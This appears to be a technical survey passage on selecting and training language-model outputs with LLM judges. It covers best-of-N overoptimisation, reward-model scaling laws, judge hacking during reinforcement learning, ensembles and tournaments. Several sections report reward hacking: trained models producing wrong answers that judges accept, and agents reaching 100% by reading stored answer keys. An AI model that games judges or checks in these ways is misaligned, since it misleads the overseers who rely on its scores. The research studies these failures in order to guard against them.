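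A judge's explanation may not reveal what drove its score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across models, the style score tracked the overall score almost perfectly, while conciseness was only weakly related to it. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also rate every aspect of it highly. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested the effect of style more directly by rewriting scientific ideas in different styles without changing their substance. The scores changed most for clarity, which can reasonably depend on the writing, and for feasibility, even though rewording an experiment doesn't make it any more or less feasible.

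A judge's formatting bias affects the selected output more when the candidates' formatting varies more. Samples from one model often look alike, particularly at low temperatures, which may be why selection hardly changed the use of lists in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Repeated selection can have a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B and used reward models to pick the best and worst as training pairs. The trained models used more bold text and lists than before, even with a reward model whose training data contained neither.

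### Wrong answers that look right

A judge can also prefer a wrong answer because it looks correct. The clearest test of this under selection is *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. The same model then judged each program from the problem and the code alone, and Zhou separately ran unit tests on the programs. The main measure is the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge approved and the share that passed the tests.

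The gap between the judge's approval rate and the pass rate grew from 0.20 with one candidate per problem to 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669) with sixteen. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's approval rate must have risen from about 47% to 88%.

The rise in approval is partly arithmetic, since a judge that approves some wrong programs is likely to approve at least one of sixteen. The flat pass rate is more troubling. In a separate check on the same problems, this judge approved about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. If those rates held within every problem, picking at random among approved programs would have raised the pass rate to about 42%. Most of the judge's apparent skill therefore didn't help it choose between programs for the same problem. This may be partly because all sixteen programs failed on some problems, where no judge could have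 helped.

Zhou also had other judges rate the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's gap was −0.106 under the strict instructions, meaning it approved too few programs, and 0.722 under the lenient ones. Gemma 3 12B's gap rose from 0.522 to 0.637, and Ministral 3 8B's from −0.094 to 0.155. Because the programs were identical, a judge's approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether the code works. A stricter prompt mainly moves the threshold for approval, which doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

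Requiring the judge to write its own solution first helped, provided it could solve the problem:

| Qwen3 judge | Gap with 16 candidates | Gap when the judge solves the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| 4B | – | 0.308 |
| 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| 14B | – | 0.225 |

For questions with one final answer, suppose a judge solves the question independently and accepts a candidate only if the answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate. This limit offers little protection if the judge often gets the answer wrong.

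A judge may accept wrong answers to questions it can solve unless it has to commit to its own answer first. Zhou tested Qwen3 4B as a judge on wrong answers to school maths questions, taken from a model trained to win the judge's approval. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when made to write down its own answer before any comparison. It could solve 93% of these questions, so the candidate's answer seems to have swayed it. The method has no obvious equivalent for essays or advice, where two good answers need not match.

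Using several judges offered less protection because they often made the same errors. On the coding problems, three judges from two model families unanimously approved 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as they would have if their errors were independent. These programs contained ordinary mistakes that happened to look right, but answers deliberately crafted to fool a judge can also earn high scores without being good.

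People make similar mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Zhou cites two further studies. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

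In these cases the judge may match human preferences quite well and still select a false answer, and volunteers who don't look anything up might not notice the error.

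## What happens as optimisation against the judge grows stronger

A judge that occasionally mistakes a convincing wrong answer for a good one does little harm when it compares two or three candidates, because for most prompts the model won't produce such an answer in so few samples. When the judge chooses among hundreds of candidates, or the model is trained on its verdicts, most of the final outputs can be wrong answers of this kind.

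### Why more candidates can make the pick worse

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact numerical example. A model has five possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Chance per sample | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

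On random samples this is an excellent judge, since its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality. But it gives its two highest scores to D and E, which are rare and poor. Best-of-N returns answer $i$ when no candidate scores higher than $i$ and at least one candidate is $i$. If $F_i$ is the chance that one sample scores no higher than $i$, and $F_{i-1}$ is the same chance for the answer ranked just below, this happens with probability $F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N$. That gives:

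| Candidates | Average judge's score | Average true quality | Picks that are D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100% |

As the first few candidates are added, the judge mostly picks C instead of A or B. With thirty candidates, C is almost always among them, so adding more mainly raises the chance that D or E appears and the judge picks it instead. Quality peaks at eight candidates, and at a hundred it is lower than that of a single random sample. The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

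The damage is limited because best-of-$N$ can return only answers the model has sampled, so selection can make any kind of answer at most $N$ times as common. If the model writes a certain kind of overrated answer once in a thousand samples, picking from thirty candidates returns it at most 3% of the time.

### Ordinary noise and rare large errors

Random noise alone doesn't produce this fall. In the normal model described earlier, more candidates keep helping, though ever more slowly.

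The result changes if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an independent error and considers only answers that score above a threshold. If large errors become rare fast enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to that of a random answer. This happens because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

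Because the errors in this theorem are independent of quality, the quality of the chosen answers at worst returns to the average. In Wahi's example, quality drops below the average because the most overrated answers are also bad.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at real reward models, including Starling 7B, which Wu and colleagues used for comparison. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. That suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it, because Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, not the errors. They also expect errors to depend on quality in practice, while their reassuring theorem assumes the two are independent.

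Best-of-N is less exposed to heavy-tailed rewards than training is. A trained model could learn to give an enormously overrated answer to a small fraction of prompts, which would raise its average reward while hardly changing its overall behaviour. Best-of-N has to find such an answer by sampling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that the reward bound for best-of-N grows only as a power of $\log N$ for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The bound limits how high the score can rise but doesn't limit how much quality can fall.

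LLM judges usually score on a fixed scale, which limits the size of any single error. Quality can still collapse if bad answers receive the top scores, as in Wahi's example, where scores also lie between 0 and 1.

### The first measurements, with a model as the gold standard

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

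They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the returned answers have the same distribution as the model's ordinary answers and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N,

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score under each method followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d)$$

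where RL is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The constants depend on the proxy. The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gain and the $\beta$ terms the later loss, so the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

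Adding candidates strengthens optimisation very slowly. The distance $d$ is 0.8 for four candidates, 1.6 for thirty, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for 60,000. This slow growth may be why experiments with ordinary numbers of candidates usually find a plateau instead of a fall.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the gold scores were more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

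Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ values, so quality declined less under strong optimisation. More training data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

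Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, and the proxy would then keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length had stopped improving them.

No people judged these answers. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one with the same architecture, so it cannot detect mistakes in the larger "gold" model itself. The later *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on preference pairs. Its gold standard was win rates judged by GPT-4, an LLM judge, again with no human check.

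### When does quality have to fall?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking for selection without training. A parameter $\theta$ controls how strongly a method selects, and raising it increases both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. For best-of-N, $\theta$ is the number of candidates. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold $\theta^\dagger$, true quality is always lower than at the threshold, although the proxy score keeps rising.

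To find out when this happens, sort a model's possible answers by the judge's score and let $r(u)$ be the true quality of the answer at percentile $u$, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average quality of the pick is then

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$, so what finally matters is quality at the very top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

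| Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the very top | As selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Declines from the start |

Their own table shows that the rise and fall happens only if quality falls at the top of the judge's ranking, though they describe it as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. A judge that is wrong about middling answers but right about the best ones would not cause it.

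Their main theorem, that $f$ can have at most one peak or trough for any bounded measure of quality, is also too general. Suppose $r(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which meets the stated conditions. Then

$$f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+10} + \frac{N}{N+100}$$

which is 0.55 for 4 candidates, 0.45 for 25 and 0.58 for 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold when quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it does in the usual story of a judge that is reliable except at the top.

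The table also doesn't show where the peak lies. In Wahi's second example, average quality falls from the start, from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four. The example keeps the same five answers, but its judge scores the worthless answer A at 0.90, above all the others. Quality rises along the ranking and drops only at the top, a pattern associated with average quality rising and then falling as $N$ grows. But A makes up half of all samples, so the peak comes before $N = 1$.

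The analysis also assumes that no two answers get the same score, but LLM judges produce many ties. If a tenth of a model's answers to a prompt score 5 out of 5, a set of thirty candidates will include at least one of them 96% of the time. Adding more candidates then changes little if ties are broken at random, because the average quality of the chosen answer settles at the average quality of all answers that score 5. Coarse scores therefore limit both the harm and the benefit of strong selection.

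### Hedging against the judge's mistakes

Khalaf and colleagues propose selecting less aggressively. One way is to stop at the best value of $N$. Another, soft best-of-N, picks at random but favours high scorers. With scores $s_i$, it returns candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda = 5$, candidates that score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 have a 5%, 36% and 59% chance of being chosen, so a single overrated candidate no longer wins automatically.

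The third method, best-of-Poisson, draws one candidate plus a random number of others, Poisson-distributed with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its only setting is $\mu$, and it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

A procedure called HedgeTune chooses the setting. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the point where stronger selection stops improving true quality. For best-of-N this means solving

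$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

In a toy example, an answer's quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is its percentile by judge score. Quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. Best-of-N works best with 12 or 13 candidates, a peak that HedgeTune found exactly. On a scale where the best answer scores 1, average quality is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 at the peak and 0.27 with a hundred candidates.

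The first experiment with generated text used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers reversed the proxy's ranking among its highest-scoring summaries and measured how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft selection did about 10% better than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates.

In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues let errors arise naturally by training proxies with 44 million parameters on the choices of AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. For some proxies, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger, the tuned methods reached the peak and soft selection avoided the later loss. Where a proxy conflicted with AlpacaRM throughout, the best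 setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

Both experiments used reward models for the proxy and the gold standard, with no LLM judges and no new human ratings. HedgeTune also needs access to the true scores it is meant to keep from falling. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model, but HedgeTune would then choose the selection strength that scores best under that model. If that model shares the selecting judge's errors, the chosen strength will be too high.

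### Training repeats the selection

Selection alone starts afresh with every prompt, but its effects accumulate if the model is trained on the selected answers. Suppose a model learns to reproduce its best-of-four picks perfectly. Applying best-of-four to the new model then gives the same distribution of answers as picking the best of sixteen from the original. Five rounds match the best of 1,024, although the model has written only twenty answers per prompt. In Wahi's first example, average quality would be 0.62 after one round, 0.63 after two, 0.35 after three and 0.10 after five. Real judges need not fail this quickly, since three rounds of self-training improved the answers in Wu and colleagues' study.

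*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested reinforcement learning against LLM judges on school maths and checked the answers against an answer key. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the probability it gave that the solution was correct. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps. AUC is the chance that, before training, the judge gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one.

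| Judge | AUC | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

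Optimising against better judges reduced accuracy less, but no judge produced a clear gain. Across all twelve combinations of model and judge, including five with a 1.5B model, the largest average improvement at any point was under 4 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. As a control, rewarding correct answers directly raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The same control gave the 0.5B model no detectable gain, so the judge can't fully explain why that model failed to improve, though it can fully explain why its accuracy fell.

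The accepted errors looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was right until the last sum, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The Qwen2.5 7B judge scored this answer 0.82.

Accuracy on sampled training answers rose in most runs. In the four combinations Wang checked, this was mostly because the model's random samples had moved closer to its greedy answers, which had hardly improved.

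Wang's two planned comparisons contradicted the idea that judge hacking gets worse as the trained model catches up with the judge. In one of them, the model further behind its judge exploited it 3.5 times sooner. However, with only twelve combinations, the study can't fully separate the effect of the gap's size from that of the judge's quality. The models and judges are also small by 2026 standards.

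A less accurate way of judging can be a better reward. Zhang and colleagues found that training on GPT-OSS-20B's scores from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on its true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the scores were less accurate. They suggest that the scores gave the models more to learn from because they produced fewer ties. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models, and neither people nor an answer key confirmed the improvement.

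### What a trained model inherits from its judge

Training can also spread a judge's mistake to prompts that the judge never scores. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 reinforcement-learning runs. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions.

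At its default threshold, the main judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made it stricter, so that it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. The table shows how often the trained models refused to name capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that they had known before training:

| Source of the reward | Qwen refused | Llama refused |
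|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 50% | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 35% | 82% | 98% |
| Majority vote of the untrained model's own samples | 9% | 11% |

Llama correctly answered twelve of the training questions about former states, but the strictest version of the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct and accepted only answers above 98%.

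To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's decisions and changed only those twelve. In a version that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve training answers earned the reward, and 90% when none did. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama could still give the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

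A grader's errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Training with graders that had the correct answers didn't carry over much either, correcting only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. But a preference for long answers carried over in all eight runs.

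A majority vote among five judges gave little protection. At the same strictness, it still made the two models refuse 85% and 95% of questions about the capitals of former states, because the judges doubted the same answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rates were similar to those from equally strict random rejection, so a developer would have noticed the problem only by checking refusals for each type of question.

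Best-of-N selection would have avoided this failure. Before training, Llama answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, so selection would have returned "Rome" however much the judge doubted it. Training offered a fixed reward for "I don't know", which let the judge's doubt affect the model's answers, and the model then gave that response to a whole category of questions.

The correctness labels in this study came from an answer key and from an audit by Claude Sonnet, which was given the reference answers. Crowdworkers checked 200 of the audited items and agreed with the audit on 93% of the 189 they could settle. The study concerns factual correctness, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in open-ended writing.

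### Training, selection and prompt search compared

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and search for a prompt that makes its answers score higher. In the first example, Wahi compares this with selection and training, using simple formulas to represent training and prompt search. With selection, quality peaked at 0.68 and fell towards 0.10. With the training formula, it reached 0.67 before falling to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried. Prompt search ended at 0.60 because its limited set of possible changes kept it from concentrating on answer E.

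The ranking of the methods depended on which mistake the judge made. When the judge overrated the common answer A instead, the prompt formula reduced quality to 0.04. The final results also depend on how far Wahi chose to push each method, so the example doesn't show that any method is generally safer. It uses no real language models, judges or human ratings.

The methods differ in what a developer can limit. The number of candidates caps how much more common an answer can become, and a KL penalty limits how far training changes the model's behaviour. Limiting the length of a prompt does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes, because one added sentence can change every answer.

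Prompt search against real LLM judges has failed in this way. Wahi reports that, in a production system for reviewing documents, one prompt change raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not make the system more precise at finding defects.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search for the instructions that would bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closest to a set of reference scores. One version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In another case, agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true success rate was 68%. These are field reports from test sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly single runs. Reviewers' decisions supplied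 the labels for the contract and compliance tests, but a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code samples.

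## Ways to make selection by judge more reliable

Each remedy below addresses only one kind of error. Most of the evidence comes from answer keys or other models, and very little from people.

### Averaging several judges

Suppose $J$ judges score the same candidate. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

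$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{J} + \rho\right)$$

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from errors that the judges share. The table applies this to the normal model from earlier sections, with quality variance and a single judge's error variance both set to 1. The correlation of 0.39 is the average Kohli found among nine judges.

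| Scorer | Error variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 71% |
| Five judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.51 | 81% |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.39 | 85% |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 91% |

Five judges therefore bring most of the available benefit, at five times the cost.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all crossed company lines, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Such shared errors matter for rules like the one in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accepts a generated database query only if every judge approves it.

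A panel of judges may not beat its best member. Kohli's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge, but on the other three it was 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best judge. Verga and colleagues had earlier reported that panels of small, diverse models beat single large judges, but Kohli notes that they compared panels with the average judge. A developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Without it, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge.

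The panel's make-up matters more when the candidates come from several models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open-weight families and found that each favoured answers from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other panels gave a different outcome from a panel balanced across families in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons.

### What an ensemble can guarantee

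Kohli studied votes on fixed items. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ask what happens when a system searches for the candidate with the highest average score. If $v$ bounds the spread of the average error, the expected loss in quality compared with the best of $N$ candidates satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{picked}}\big] \le 2\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

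The bound assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale. It also assumes that their errors average zero over the possible answers to a prompt, apart from a constant offset that doesn't affect the ranking, and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The candidates don't have to be independent. The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors keep these properties at every step. Training against the judges could easily break that condition, because the model may move towards answers that all of them overrate.

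The bound is loose. With five judges from the table above and thirty candidates, it allows a loss of 3.7 standard deviations of quality, but the gap between a random pick and the best candidate is only 2.0. The normal model predicts a loss of about 0.4. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the loss never exceeded 12% of the bound.

Their other main result, which is more useful in practice, is that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds a point to answers with emoji. The scores are then exactly what they would be if emoji made answers one point better. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, so a panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

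Detecting an error shared by a whole panel of judges requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an answer key. A stronger judge is a poor substitute because its own random errors look like errors the panel shares. Using two outside measures solves this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. An answer key and a human rating might meet that condition, but two related language models probably wouldn't.

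Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on school maths problems, using an answer key to check the results. A very small model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 candidates for each of 120 test problems. A perfect selector would have returned a correct answer to 36.7% of the problems. Averaging five judges' scores achieved 10.0%, and using only the judge that had done best on separate data achieved 7.5%, a difference within the margin of error. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest score or weighting judges by their error correlations, didn't beat the plain average. Compared with the average single judge, the five judges together raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced the overstatement of quality.

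They also derived a certificate that would bound the loss using real data instead of assumptions about the error distribution. It was uninformative with 80 test pairs, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. No people rated these outputs. The best human evidence for ensembles remains the translation study by Kovacs and colleagues, in which raters preferred translations chosen by combined metrics to those produced by greedy decoding.

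### Finer scores from a single judge

A judge that answers "8" for two candidates may still lean towards one of them. Suppose it gives the first a 10% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, and the second 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.2 and 7.8. The finer score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k} k \; p(\text{score} = k)$$

It needs no extra judge calls, but it does need access to the judge's token probabilities.

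*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two approaches on pairs of answers. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows percentage accuracy when the judge scored each answer on its own, on a scale of 1 to 9. For MT-Bench, it includes only pairs on which the human voters were unanimous. A tie counts as half right.

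| Judge | Explains before scoring | RewardBench, likeliest score | RewardBench, average | MT-Bench, likeliest score | MT-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Yes | 64.3 | 64.6 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | No | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

For Prometheus, averaging over the possible scores helped only when the judge gave its score without an explanation. After writing an explanation, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score, so averaging changes little. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of MBR with best-of-N, the Prometheus judge wrote an explanation and then gave a whole-number score. Best-of-N might have done better with averaged scores, though Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on pairs, not selection.

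Asking for a score out of 99 instead of averaging did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs with nine levels and on 20% with ninety-nine. On the pairs that tied with nine levels, the probability-weighted average scores were 72% accurate, so the probabilities contained information that the most likely score had lost.

A developer without access to probabilities can ask the judge for several scores and average them. The variance formula for a panel also applies to repeated scores from one judge, with $\rho$ as the share of the error that recurs every time. Averaging reduces random variation but not the judge's consistent biases, which may be why Landesberg found that five scores per answer broke most ties but raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Landesberg also simulated a version that used fewer calls by rescoring only the top two candidates,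 and only when their scores were close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 51.4% with 20 calls.

### Tournaments and their bias

Pairwise comparison forces the judge to separate close candidates. A round robin among thirty candidates takes 435 comparisons, or 870 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament takes 29 comparisons, or 58 calls. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses knockouts for best-of-N and decides each match by majority vote over repeated comparisons. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), several verifiers vote on each match.

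*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that a round robin always selects an acceptable candidate if there is at least one and the judge is right on every pair that contains one acceptable and one unacceptable candidate. If $B$ candidates are unacceptable, every acceptable candidate wins at least $B$ comparisons, while an unacceptable one can beat only the other $B-1$ unacceptable candidates. The guarantee holds however the judge orders the acceptable candidates. A knockout has the same guarantee, since an acceptable candidate can lose only to another acceptable one.

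Real judges make mistakes on such pairs, and in a knockout a single loss eliminates a candidate. The best of 32 candidates has to win five matches. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the best candidate has a 59% chance of winning all five. At 75% accuracy, the chance is 24%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* reports that losing a strong candidate early was rarely a problem in practice.

Correcting for order effects takes more compute, because each pair has to be judged in both orders. The judges tested by Awuni and colleagues reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Those judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones are more consistent, but a tournament that shows each pair only once still risks deciding close matches by the order of the answers.

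Comparing answers can also strengthen a judge's bias. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used two sets of human-labelled pairs: ordinary answers from MT-Bench, and 319 adversarial pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Judge | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, pairwise | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, notes first |
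|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Pairwise judging did better than scoring each answer separately on ordinary answers, but worse on deceptive ones. Part of this contrast comes from how the separate scores were calculated. On MT-Bench they were whole numbers, which tie more often than the averages over token probabilities used for the adversarial pairs. These ties could explain much of the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench, but they can't explain why GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when comparing adversarial answers.

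Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge then chose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write notes on each answer separately before comparing the two. The last column shows that this recovered all of the loss for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and more than half for GPT-4, but little for GPT-4o. PREPAIR requires one extra call per candidate, and a tournament can reuse the notes in every match.

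The loss from pairwise judging shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for 2026 judges. But searching many candidates tends to turn up answers that look better than they are, so the adversarial column may be the better guide to a large tournament.

### Staying near typical answers

Another approach is to give the judge's score less influence over which output is chosen. Khalaf and colleagues' hedging methods do this by selecting less aggressively, while adding a consensus term favours candidates that resemble the model's other answers.

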